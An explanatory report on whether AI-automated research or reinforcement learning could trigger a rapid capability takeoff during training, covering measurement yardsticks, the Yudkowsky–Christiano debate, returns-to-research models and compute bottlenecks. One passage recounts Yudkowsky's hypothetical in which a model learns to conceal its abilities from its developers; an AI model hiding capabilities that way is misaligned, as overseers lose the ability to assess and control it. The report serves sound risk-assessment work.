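# Could AI-run research or large-scale reinforcement learning cause a rapid capability takeoff during training?

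## What a rapid takeoff during training would be

A takeoff is a period in which AI capability rises much faster than its past trend, either in a sudden jump or by steady acceleration. A takeoff during training would start inside the developer's laboratory, before the public could use or examine the model. This possibility is more pressing in 2026 than it was a few years ago because AI systems now do part of the research that produces their successors, and developers spend heavily on reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward.

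### How developers build a frontier model

Training a frontier model, one of the most capable of its day, begins with pretraining. The developer takes a neural network with random settings, feeds it a very large body of text and code, and has it predict each token (a word or part of a word) from the tokens before it. A training program computes how badly the network's probabilities fitted the real text, then adjusts the network to make that text more likely (Greene, 2026, *Compression and Intelligence*). The product is a base model. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that the other methods in modern AI mostly harness the intelligence that pretraining creates.

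Reinforcement learning (RL) comes next. The model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training strengthens whatever led to high scores. When a program can check the answers, as with mathematics or code, this is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, credits RL with teaching models to solve science problems, write code and behave as helpful, honest and harmless assistants. Kaplan is the chief science officer of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Throughout training, the developer saves checkpoints, which are copies of the unfinished model that staff can test while the run continues.

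The developer then tests the finished model for dangerous abilities and bad behaviour, lets its own staff use it, and may release it to the public. These steps can overlap.

Capability can therefore rise at several points before the public sees it. A better base model exists before RL begins. An RL run can add ability that nobody notices until someone tests a checkpoint. The developer's staff, including the researchers building the next model, can then use the trained model internally for months.

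Anthropic's figures show how far a company's unreleased models can be ahead of its public ones. On December 4, 2026, Kaplan published data on three unreleased models, from August, September and November. They were scored on AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks (standard tests) into one scale. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on the data, the November model scored 186.3, against 179.4 for Claude Fable 5.2, the company's strongest released model. That 6.9-point gap is larger than the 4.7 points between two earlier public releases, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. Anthropic's staff were already using the November model, and outsiders learned of it because the company chose to publish the data.

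### Three events that are easy to confuse

**A jump** is a large gain within one training run, or between two successive checks. For example, an RL run might produce a competent programming assistant on Monday and a model that can direct a research project by Friday. Safeguards that suited the first model might be useless for the second. The nearest public example involves successive models rather than a single run. OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 had almost the same pretraining loss (a measure of how badly a base model predicts unseen text) but very different capability scores.

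| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | AECI score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |

*The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the gain from GPT-4o to o3 to RL. Anthropic's models have a similar history. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all had a loss of 0.279, while their scores rose from 130 to 132.9 to 140.5. These cases are good evidence that later training can add a great deal to base models of about equal quality. They reveal little about how sudden the gains were, because GPT-4o and o3 were released eleven months apart and the figures do not show how ability rose within any run.

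**A faster pace between generations** means that each model improves on the last by somewhat more than before, or arrives somewhat sooner, without any single step being remarkable. This has already happened. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) began rising 90% faster in April 2024. A later Epoch AI analysis estimated that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI introduced the first reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before answering. Models without such reasoning had gained 6 points a year. Pretraining loss later began to fall faster too. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that OpenAI's loss has fallen by 0.156 a year since February 2026, compared with 0.022 a year before then.

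A faster pace does not by itself show that AI is speeding up AI research. Around the 2024 change, developers were using more RL, spending more computation on each answer and training models to reason in text, all within a few months, according to Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?*. One of the four metrics in that analysis, based on the coding benchmark WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration. WeirdML V2 gives models five attempts and no external tools, and Epoch suggests that recent RL training has not focused on such conditions.

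In a **software intelligence explosion**, AI progress keeps accelerating because of the research loop, the cycle in which better AI does more AI research, which produces better AI. The acceleration comes from better software alone, on a fixed stock of computing hardware. Nobody has observed such an explosion, so any example is hypothetical.

Suppose a laboratory hands all its research to AI and buys no more chips. The AI researchers take 12 months to double the efficiency of the laboratory's software. The same chips can now run more of them, or smarter ones, and the next doubling takes 8 months. If every doubling takes two thirds as long as the one before, five doublings, a 32-fold gain, take about 31 months instead of the 60 they would take at the original pace. If every doubling instead took 50% longer than the one before, progress would continue but keep slowing. The outcome depends on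 the returns to research, the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles.

Part of the loop already exists. ABC News' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026) reports Anthropic's statement that Claude leads 26% of the company's model research and development, meaning it can complete most of a given task from a high-level prompt, under human supervision. The article also notes that some companies use "recursive self-improvement" for any contribution by AI to improving models, while others use it only for full autonomy. A loop in the first, weaker sense can run for years without speeding up.

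The three events can also occur separately. RL could produce a jump without AI-run research, and a research loop could accelerate through many small steps without a jump. But a jump in research ability might set off an explosion.

### Yardsticks

Pretraining loss is the earliest measurement available, because it needs only a base model. If the model gave the token that actually came next a probability of one half, its "surprisal" on that token is 1 bit. At one eighth it is 3 bits. The loss is the average over a text of T tokens:

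loss = −(1/T) × Σ log₂ p(token t | all earlier tokens)

Perplexity expresses loss on another scale. Loss doesn't saturate the way benchmarks do when the best models get nearly everything right. But it leaves out whatever RL adds, so GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss in the table above yet scores below both o1 and o3. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, TheZvi (2026) noted that OpenAI's loss barely moved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. Over the same period, the ECI score rose from about 126 to 153. Loss also depends on the test text and on how a developer divides text into tokens, so OpenAI's 0.9 and Anthropic's 0.279 aren't comparable. Nobody has been able to predict which abilities will appear at which loss.

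Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* describes an index that measures finished models on nearly 40 benchmarks and is meant to follow progress for longer than any one test can. It estimates each model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty together, much as some school examinations are scored. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150, but a ten-point gain need not represent the same increase in ability at every part of the scale. Epoch AI acknowledges that developers can optimise for particular benchmarks and so earn scores that overstate what their models can do. GPT-5.5 Pro's score of 161.7 has a 90% interval from 159.0 to 164.9, so a two-point difference between checks could be noise.

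AECI scores are on a different scale from Epoch's public index, ECI. Anthropic adapted Epoch's method and added hundreds of benchmarks, most of them private, and the reference page *Epoch AI* warns against comparing the two directly. Claude Fable 5, for example, scored 162.5 on ECI and 169.9 on AECI.

A more practical measure is the time horizon, developed by the evaluation group METR, which is the length of task a model can complete half the time. METR sets each task's length by timing skilled people and taking the geometric mean of their successful attempts. METR's David Rein gave examples in an interview with Filan, *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*. Picking the file most likely to contain a password takes a person seconds, writing a short script to process a data file takes minutes, and repairing a neural network whose internal word representations have been scrambled takes about eight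 hours. The horizon doubled about every seven months over roughly six years, and about every three and a half months among the 2024 and 2025 models that *METR Time Horizons* discusses.

A model with a horizon of eight hours may still be unable to replace a worker for a day. The tasks come mainly from software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and the model fails half of its attempts at tasks of that length. Automatic grading can also overstate a model's ability. METR's *Notes* include a finding from March 2026 that maintainers of software projects would reject roughly half of the AI-written code changes that pass the tests in one popular benchmark.

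Effective compute is the computation used in training multiplied by the efficiency gains from better algorithms and data. A developer that uses ten times as much computation, with methods that need a third as much for the same result, has raised effective compute thirtyfold. Raw computation alone is now a misleading measure. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed in December 2026 that most Claude models of that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, the threshold at which California and New York law treats a model as a frontier model. However, effective compute can't be measured directly. Estimating the efficiency gain requires comparing models on another measure, often pretraining loss, and the estimate then has the same gaps as that measure.

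### The argument over the shape of a takeoff

The idea of a rapid takeoff is much older than the measurements. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), I. J. Good, a mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing, imagined a machine that could far surpass any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better one, and Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. His argument does not establish how long each redesign would take or whether improvements would become harder to find.

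Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, addressed that gap. He popularised the term "recursive self-improvement" and, according to *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026), the idea of a "seed AI" that repeatedly improves itself. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, he recast Good's argument as a question about the returns on using intelligence to produce more intelligence. The economist Robin Hanson debated him in 2008. Yudkowsky thought that one project could quickly pull far ahead of everyone else. Hanson expected many small innovations, spread across many competing and trading groups, to speed up the whole economy rather than let one laboratory break away.

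Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, revived and extended the gradual view in *Takeoff speeds* (2018). He reasoned that a slightly worse version of a technology is easier to build, so somebody builds it first. He argued that a slightly worse version of an incredibly intelligent AI would already transform the world. Large changes should therefore come before the most powerful systems do. He made this view testable by predicting that world output will double over some four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. A four-year doubling means growth of about 19% a year, several times the usual rate. Christiano called this a "slow" takeoff, although it would be faster than any economic growth on record.

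In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), Yudkowsky replied that precursors always exist but need not have a proportionate effect. The first nuclear pile was almost self-sustaining an hour before it became so, and chimpanzees have most of the brain machinery of humans but far less than a tenth of the impact. Christiano answered that the chimpanzee case differs from AI because evolution was not selecting for usefulness, whereas engineers are, so usefulness should rise more smoothly in AI. Yudkowsky still takes the case to show that a small change in design can bring a large and very general gain.

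Yudkowsky therefore predicted a different lead-up, with growth staying near 5% a year until an abrupt end. He expected regulation and institutional delay to keep AI's effects out of the economy, and people to recognise the precursors mainly in hindsight. In one of his illustrations, takeoff happens during training. A developer uses an AI internally to help build smaller AIs, its successor rebuilds itself, and the excited staff give it ten times the computing time. A later version learns to conceal its abilities. Yudkowsky offered this as one possibility among many, and the extra computing time means it would not count as a purely software-driven explosion.

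Events up to December 2026 don't show whether Christiano or Yudkowsky is right. Widely used AI and a steadily rising ECI fit Christiano's view, but world output is growing far more slowly than 19% a year, and Yudkowsky also expected impressive precursors. Their positions overlapped, and Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* put Christiano's probability of a fast takeoff at about one in three. Christiano's test would also give a laboratory little warning, since a model could become dangerous there well before it affected economic statistics.

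Later work, such as the textbook by the French AI safety centre CeSIA, separates a takeoff's speed from its continuity. Tom Davidson's report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, measured a takeoff by the time between AI that could readily do 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, and AI that could do all of them. He estimated that this would take about three years, with significantly superhuman AI within a year after that. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* compared this to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but very steep. In Nick Bostrom's older definitions, which AI Impacts sets beside Christiano's, a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. Three years is moderate by that standard, though many writers call it slow. It is more useful for a developer to compare a takeoff's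 speed with its own testing schedule, since a team that tests every two months would see a smooth six-week rise as a jump.

### Questions for an assessor

Someone judging the risk in a real training programme has to answer these questions, roughly in this order:

1. Which event is in question, on which yardstick, and over what period?
2. If AI did all of the research, would each improvement come sooner than the last?
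3. Would a shortage of computing power for experiments stop the speed-up?
4. How much more ability will RL add, and on what kinds of task?
5. Could a large gain arrive within one run, between two checkpoints?
6. How much does AI already speed up AI research, and does the recent fall in pretraining loss reflect that?
7. If the measured pace continues or changes, what should the developer expect next, and when?
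8. Would the developer's tests reveal a jump before staff put the model to work?
9. Once the developer knew, could it stop or slow down in time?

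## Working out whether AI research on AI would speed itself up

When AI does the research, every gain in software efficiency lets the same chips run more AI researchers. But researchers find the easiest improvements first, so each further gain takes more work. Whether progress accelerates depends on which effect is stronger.

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson illustrated this with a toy example in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), published by the research organisation Forethought. In the example, one AI writes one research paper a month, and two papers are enough to double efficiency. After two months, the same chips can run two AIs. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two AIs need three months to write them. If the one after that takes 18 papers, four AIs need four and a half months, so progress is slowing. But if the second doubling takes only three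 papers, the two AIs finish in a month and a half, so progress is accelerating. Progress accelerates if each doubling of efficiency takes less than twice as many papers as the one before.

### The growth equation

Economists who study innovation have a standard equation for this. Let A be the level of AI software, measured by how much AI work a fixed set of chips can do, and let E be research effort. Then

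growth rate of A = c × E^λ × A^(−β)

The constant c sets the overall pace. The exponent λ (lambda) accounts for researchers repeating each other's work. With λ = 0.6, twice as many researchers working in parallel raise the pace by only 52%. The exponent β (beta) describes how quickly ideas become harder to find. With β = 0.5, the same researchers make progress 29% more slowly once software has doubled.

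Now suppose AI does all the research on fixed hardware. Doubling A doubles the number of AI researchers that the chips can run, so E is proportional to A. Putting A in place of E, and folding the constant of proportion into c, gives

growth rate of A = c × A^(λ−β)

If λ is larger than β, so that λ/β is greater than 1, growth speeds up as software improves. If they are equal, software keeps doubling at a steady pace, and if λ is smaller, growth slows down.

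This ratio is r, the returns to research. If software improves at a steady rate in a laboratory run by people, the boost from extra researchers must exactly cancel the drag from harder ideas. That happens when software doubles λ/β times for every doubling of research effort. So r can be calculated from historical data by dividing the number of times software doubled by the number of times research effort doubled over the same period.

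### A worked example

Suppose the first doubling after full automation takes four months. Each later doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, that factor is 0.93. The table shows how long a laboratory would need for ten doublings, roughly a thousandfold gain, with λ held at 0.6.

| β | r | Second doubling | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
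| 0.2 | 3 | 3.0 months | 0.3 months | 15 months |
| 0.5 | 1.2 | 3.7 months | 2.1 months | 30 months |
| 0.6 | 1 | 4.0 months | 4.0 months | 40 months |
| 0.8 | 0.75 | 4.6 months | 13.9 months | 81 months |

With r at 1.2, the laboratory is by definition in a software intelligence explosion, but progress accelerates gradually. After more than two years, a doubling still takes about two months.

The starting speed matters as much as r. If the first doubling took two months instead of four, the laboratory with r = 1.2 would finish in 15 months, saving about as much time as it would by raising r to 3. A laboratory with r = 0.75 would slow down throughout, but if its first doubling took one month, it would finish in 20 months, ten months sooner than the laboratory with r = 1.2 and a four-month first doubling.

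Progress is faster in Forethought's own examples because they ignore duplicated effort, which amounts to setting λ at 1. If the first doubling takes a month and r is 3, the next four take about 19, 12, 8 and 5 days. Even with r at 0.7, when each doubling takes 35% longer than the last, software still improves about thirtyfold in just under a year.

Taken literally, the equation gives infinitely good software after about 60 months in the r = 1.2 case, because the doubling times shrink towards zero. Real software can't become infinitely good, so a forecast also needs an assumption about when returns start to fall.

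### Estimates of the returns to research

Forethought put the most trust in an estimate from Epoch AI's work on image recognition. Between 2012 and 2022, the computation needed to train a system to a given accuracy halved about every nine months. Epoch AI measured effort by the number of researchers in the field and estimated r at 1.4. It has published similar estimates for other software, including chess programs and solvers for logic problems.

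Two more recent sources deal with language models. Ho and Whitfill revisited the question for Epoch AI in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. Tadepalli (2026), who works at the AI governance research organisation GovAI, collected the published figures and added a new one in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*.

| Kind of software | Central estimate of r | Range | Source |
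|---|---|---|---|
| Image recognition | 1.4 | 0.8–2.4 | Epoch AI, as used by Forethought |
| Image recognition | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 | Ho and Whitfill |
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | Ho and Whitfill |
| Mostly language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | Tadepalli |
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | Epoch AI |
| Reinforcement learning (data needed) | 1.6 | not given | Epoch AI |
| Logic-problem solvers | 3.5 | not given | Epoch AI |
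| Linear programming | 1.1 | not given | Epoch AI |

Most of the central estimates are above 1, but most of the ranges run from below 1 to above it. Chess and logic solvers are also poor guides to language models.

Tadepalli's calculation shows how little data such an estimate uses. He blended four measures of how fast AI becomes more efficient at a fixed level of performance. He gave half the weight to an estimate by Hans Gundlach and colleagues of how fast better algorithms, rather than cheaper hardware, have cut the price of reaching a given score on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions. The blend gives 1.33 doublings of efficiency a year. Staff numbers at the leading AI companies have grown about 2.4-fold a year since late 2022, which is 1.24 doublings a year. Dividing 1.33 by 1.24 gives 1.07.

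In March 2025, Forethought's best guess was that r was between 1 and 4, because the historical figures leave out much of what makes newer models useful. It lowered this to between 0.5 and 2 for a laboratory whose hardware stays fixed. In August, Davidson and Thomas Houlden estimated r at 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6, in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). They reached this estimate by making five adjustments to the image-recognition figure.

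| Adjustment | r afterwards |
|---|---|
| Starting point: image recognition | 1.4 |
| Better training also makes models more capable, which is worth more than extra copies | 2.8 |
| Fine-tuning, prompting and similar methods add further gains | 4 |
| Computing power for experiments would stop growing | 3 |
| Researchers could no longer exploit algorithms that work only on ever larger hardware | 1.7 |
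| Returns will have worsened by 2030 | 1.2 |

The final value is close to the first only because large upward and downward corrections nearly cancel, and several of those corrections are guesses. The first correction doubles r, a compromise between small machine-learning experiments, which suggested a factor of 1.7, and studies of human productivity, which suggested 2.5. Using 1.7 and keeping every other step in proportion gives a final r of about 1.0, right on the threshold. The evidence is therefore compatible with the loop accelerating or not, even though the final estimate is 1.2.

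### How much progress could fit into a year

The August report also simulated what happens after full automation. The simulation starts with a company that replaces each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast, which multiplies research labour by 900. It also requires a value for the initial speed-up, the factor by which software progress jumps when these systems start work.

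That factor is far below 900, because the new researchers duplicate each other's work and share a fixed amount of computing power for experiments. In one of Forethought's calculations, having thirty times as many researchers speeds up progress by a factor of 2.8, and thirty times the thinking speed multiplies that by 5.5, for a total of about 15. When five AI researchers were asked directly how much software progress would speed up, their answers implied a factor of 10. Their answers about separate sources of speed-up, such as fewer bugs and smaller experiments, implied a factor of 28. Forethought chose a cautious median of 8, with a range from 2 to 32.

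The authors ran the model many times with values drawn from these ranges. Hardware stayed fixed in every run.

| Progress at the recent overall rate | Within one year | Within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years' worth | about 60% | about 40% |
| At least 10 years' worth | about 20% | about 10% |

Three years of progress is roughly the difference between GPT-2 and the first ChatGPT, or between that ChatGPT and o3. Forethought assumes that software and increased computing power each contributed half of recent progress, so with hardware fixed, three years of overall progress takes six years' worth of software progress.

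A constant eightfold speed-up, with r at exactly 1, would reach that mark without an explosion, giving eight years of software progress, or four years of overall progress, in one year. The 60% figure therefore depends heavily on the initial speed-up, which is estimated mainly from surveys and judgement. The ten-year result is harder to reach because it generally needs returns that stay high for a long time and software that is still very far from its limits.

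The probabilities also depend on the chosen inputs. The simulations draw r from a range of 0.4 to 3.6, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, so 58% of them start with r above 1. Davidson and Houlden call the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and put little faith in the specific numbers.

In the simulations, the process ends because r falls by the same amount with each doubling of software, reaching zero at the limit of what software can do. If r starts at 1.2, it drops below 1 after one sixth of the doublings needed to reach that limit. Progress then slows, although it may remain much faster than today for some time.

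Nobody knows where the limit is. Forethought puts it 6 to 16 factors of ten above the first system that can automate all AI research. It assumes that such a system takes about 10²⁸ operations to train, while a human brain performs perhaps 10²⁴ over a lifetime of learning. This suggests room for a ten-thousandfold improvement, or 4 factors of ten, which Forethought widens to a range of 2 to 6. It adds another 4 to 10 because AI could learn more efficiently than people, for example by using better data and avoiding the brain's physical constraints. The economists Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett doubt that an explosion would last for more than one factor of ten.

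Training time could also slow the loop, because a new frontier model can take months to train, however quickly AI researchers think of improvements. Forethought argues that a laboratory can use some of its efficiency gains to shorten training runs. With a thirtyfold gain, for example, it could train in a third of the time and still have a tenfold gain left for a better model. When Forethought added this to its simulations, the chance of fitting three years of progress into one hardly changed.

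In another variant, AI's contribution grew gradually over five years instead of arriving all at once, so earlier systems made some of the easy improvements before full automation. The chance of fitting ten years into one nevertheless rose from 17% to 32%. The authors attribute the rise to the higher r and more distant limit they assumed for the earlier starting date.

### When AI does only part of the research

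As of 2026, no laboratory has handed all its research over to AI, so assessing whether AI research would speed itself up requires a model of partial automation. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, first published July 2026) provides one. Its nine authors include Tom Cunningham and Parker Whitfill of METR.

Instead of the ambiguous "recursive self-improvement", the authors ask when AI progress would show "self-sustaining acceleration", meaning that it keeps speeding up with no growth in human labour, computing power or any other outside input. They draw AI development as a set of arrows. Better algorithms make models more capable, more capable models add to research effort, and research effort produces better algorithms. Each arrow has an elasticity, which is the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. In the simplest version,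 acceleration sustains itself if

returns to research × response of research effort to capability × response of capability to algorithms > 1

The first factor is r. If AI did all the research and every gain in efficiency produced an equal gain in research effort, the other two factors would multiply to 1, and the condition would be the usual r > 1. With partial automation, better algorithms usually raise research effort by less than they raise efficiency, so the threshold for r is higher.

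The paper takes r to be about 1, because algorithms have improved about threefold a year and research inputs have grown at about the same rate. It estimates the third factor at 6.5 from the relationship between training compute and ECI scores. With these values, the acceleration would sustain itself if each additional ECI point raised research effort by at least 15%.

Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers more productive. By April 2026, Anthropic's engineers were reporting a fourfold labour uplift, which is a compound increase of about 9% a point. To meet the condition, research effort would have had to rise about tenfold over the same 16 points.

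Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop is not yet strong enough to sustain itself but seems to be getting stronger. The fourfold figure is probably too high, since it comes from engineers' own estimates. Faster engineers also do not speed up research by the same factor when experiments need computing power. Both problems suggest the true figure is below 9%. But 9% is an average over more than a year, and if recent models have helped more per point than earlier ones, the current figure is higher. The calculation also combines the ECI score of one model with an uplift reported for another, Claude Mythos Preview.

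The 15% threshold is just as uncertain. The paper cites estimates of algorithmic progress that range from 1.5-fold a year, for small-scale training, to tenfold a year. If algorithms improved tenfold a year while research inputs grew threefold, r would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7% a point, so the same 9% would be enough. In a note published by METR (2026), Whitfill and Cunningham themselves call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

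The paper is more useful for showing how a real acceleration could stay narrow or fade. AI might become much better at improving algorithms without improving as much at other work, because a program can check whether code runs faster but not whether a business plan is sound. Or AI might speed up only part of the development process. If two steps each account for half the cost of training a model, and AI can make only one of them cheaper, training would become at most twice as efficient, even if that step became free. The paper's term for this result is a "growth spurt".

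Tadepalli makes a similar point about the research itself. In the basic equation, enough weak researchers can replace any strong one, so enough first-year students would match the best AI scientist in the world. He finds this implausible, so his model separates two kinds of progress. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency is how much of that work a given amount of computing power can do. If capability stalls, the tasks that still need humans limit the pace of research. If efficiency stalls, the laboratory has to spread the same computing power over more tasks. An explosion requires returns above 1 on both capability and efficiency.

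For capability, Tadepalli combined METR's time horizons with data on how long research tasks take. He estimated that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work that still needs people. This gave capability returns of 3.45 (range 0.60 to 8.22), far above his 1.07 for efficiency. Both conditions held in 49% of his simulations, but he warns against treating that figure as the probability of an explosion, because it reflects how he chose the inputs. The more robust result is that efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80% of the simulations. If that is right, a developer would learn more about the loop by tracking how fast its models become cheaper to run at a fixed level of ability than which new tasks they can do.

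The model has important gaps. It leaves out computing power for experiments and never reaches full automation. It also treats an AI with better research judgement than any human as just a more efficient worker.

### Testing the historical estimates

Every estimate of r comes from a period when people did the research and all the inputs grew together. AI companies hired more staff while they bought more chips and collected more data. This makes it hard to tell how much of the improvement in software came from the researchers, which matters because only the number of researchers would grow in a software intelligence explosion.

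A simple test is to recalculate r with different but defensible measures. The table shows the results, using figures that Tadepalli reports. Only the first row is his baseline.

| Measure of efficiency | Doublings a year | Measure of research effort | Doublings a year | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tadepalli's blend | 1.33 | Staff at leading AI companies | 1.24 | 1.07 |
| Tadepalli's blend | 1.33 | Those staff plus computing power for experiments | 1.66 | 0.80 |
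| Tadepalli's blend | 1.33 | Research and engineering staff across the AI sector | 0.30 | 4.4 |
| Price of a fixed score on science questions | 1.69 | Staff at leading AI companies | 1.24 | 1.36 |
| Gains that work at any scale of training | 0.13 | Staff at leading AI companies | 1.24 | 0.10 |

The results range from 0.10 to 4.4, and no row is obviously the right one. Company staff numbers include people who do no research, and they don't account for ideas that companies take from universities. A count of the whole sector includes many people whose work never reaches a frontier model. Including computing power for experiments brings r below 1. Holding that computing power fixed would lower r further, by an amount that depends on how well extra labour can substitute for it.

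The last row reflects a problem with hardware. In separate work, Gundlach and colleagues retrained older kinds of language model with and without particular innovations. They accounted for an efficiency gain of almost 7,000-fold between 2012 and 2023, but all except a factor of about 2.6 came from changes whose benefit depends on the scale of training. Some algorithms help little until a developer has a very large number of chips. If most progress is of this kind, a laboratory with fixed hardware would run out of improvements much sooner than the historical r suggests. Josephson, in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, reached the related conclusion that the algorithmic improvements that help most at large scale also take the most computing power to find and test.

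Cunningham and colleagues urge caution in the other direction, because companies may have found algorithms that suit growing hardware only because their own hardware was growing. They had little reason to look for methods that make the most of a fixed number of chips. AI researchers with no prospect of more hardware would look for those methods, and nobody knows how many exist.

Dividing the two growth rates gives r only if software has been improving at a constant rate. If progress is still accelerating in response to a burst of hiring, the ratio underestimates r, because the new staff have not yet had their full effect. Tadepalli's figures also cover different periods. His staff numbers start in late 2022, his inference prices run from April 2024 to November 2025, and most of his other efficiency data go back to about 2012.

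Finally, full automation would take research far outside the range of the data. Multiplying labour by 900, as Forethought assumes, would be like doing about eight years of hiring at the recent rate all at once. The historical record doesn't show how much work so many researchers would duplicate, and it doesn't include researchers who think thirty times as fast as people or who can copy everything a colleague knows.

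Ho and Whitfill argue that the data and assumptions in this debate are weaker than most people realise, and that experiments are the best way to improve them. A developer is well placed to run some. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power and comparing their progress. Using AI agents in place of human staff would make this cheaper. The cheapest option is to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, with twice the computing power, and with both. A developer could also calculate r from its own accounts, by dividing the growth in its algorithmic efficiency by the growth in its research spending, adjusted for price changes. Outsiders can't do this, because the leading companies haven't published how much of their research spending goes to staff, to experiments and to running AI researchers.

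## Testing whether limited compute would stop the speed-up

AI researchers need computing power to test their ideas. To test a new training method, a researcher usually has to train one model with it and one without it, then compare the results. Many ideas fail at this stage. According to Anson Ho of Epoch AI, Alex Paino, who helped to pretrain GPT-4.5, has described how many innovations look good in small models but not in large ones. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used 90% of its research and development compute in 2024 for experiments and only 10% for final training runs.

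After research is fully automated, a laboratory might have millions of AI researchers with far more ideas than its chips could test. Running them would also take chips. Cunningham and colleagues quote OpenAI's July 2026 statement that the share of its research compute used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months. If the stock of hardware is fixed, such growth eventually leaves fewer chips for experiments.

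### A ceiling on research output

Economists often describe how two inputs combine with a constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) production function. Let K be the compute available for experiments, L the amount of research labour, and F the research output that they produce together:

F = [α × K^ρ + (1 − α) × L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

The weight α (alpha) reflects how much compute matters at the starting point. The exponent ρ (rho) determines how well compute and labour can replace each other. Economists usually express this as the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which equals 1/(1 − ρ). If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute, a laboratory that minimises its costs will raise its ratio of compute to labour by σ%. When σ is above 1, extra labour can make up for missing compute without limit. When σ is below 1, ρ is negative and a fixed amount of compute limits output, however much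 labour is added.

If ρ is negative, L^ρ shrinks towards zero as labour grows, so research output approaches a ceiling of α^(1/ρ) × K. With equal weights and compute fixed at 1, the ceiling is 2^(−1/ρ). If ρ is −0.2, for example, unlimited labour raises output at most 2^5 = 32-fold. The table also shows the effect of multiplying labour by 900, the increase Forethought assumes for the start of full automation.

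| ρ | σ | Output with 900 times the labour | Output with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 30-fold | no ceiling |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 17-fold | 1,024-fold |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 10-fold | 32-fold |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 4.8-fold | 5.7-fold |
| −0.5 | 0.67 | 3.7-fold | 4-fold |
| −1 | 0.5 | 2-fold | 2-fold |

A ceiling does not rule out a period of rapid progress. Suppose that software efficiency triples each year before automation, that researchers never duplicate each other's work (λ = 1), and that ideas become harder to find at the rate β = 0.5. If ρ is −0.2, unlimited labour would double efficiency ten times, a thousandfold gain, in about 21 months. By then, ideas would be so much harder to find that progress would have slowed to its pre-automation pace. If ρ is −0.5, progress would slow to that pace after only four doublings, in about 16 months.

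The ceiling also depends heavily on the weights. If a laboratory spends its money efficiently, α equals compute's share of research spending. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries make up about a third of the cost of developing a model. If compute accounts for the other two thirds, the ceiling at ρ = −0.2 falls from 32-fold to about 8-fold.

Whitfill and Wu put the CES function into the growth equation for software in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), with AI doing the research on fixed hardware. If σ is above 1, endless acceleration requires only that r, the returns to research, be above 1. If σ is exactly 1, r multiplied by labour's weight must be above 1, so r must be above 2 if labour and compute have equal weights. If σ is below 1, progress can keep accelerating only if ideas become easier to find as software improves.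 They consider this fairly implausible, because human researchers alone could then cause an intelligence explosion.

### Evidence from four AI companies

To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese developer DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Each of their 27 observations covered one company in one year. They looked at how research compute per employee changed as wages rose relative to the rental price of chips.

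They estimated σ in two ways. The raw-compute version counts all computation equally and gives a σ of 2.58, which would mean that labour could easily replace compute. The frontier-experiment version counts how many experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest models, and gives a σ of −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in theory, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

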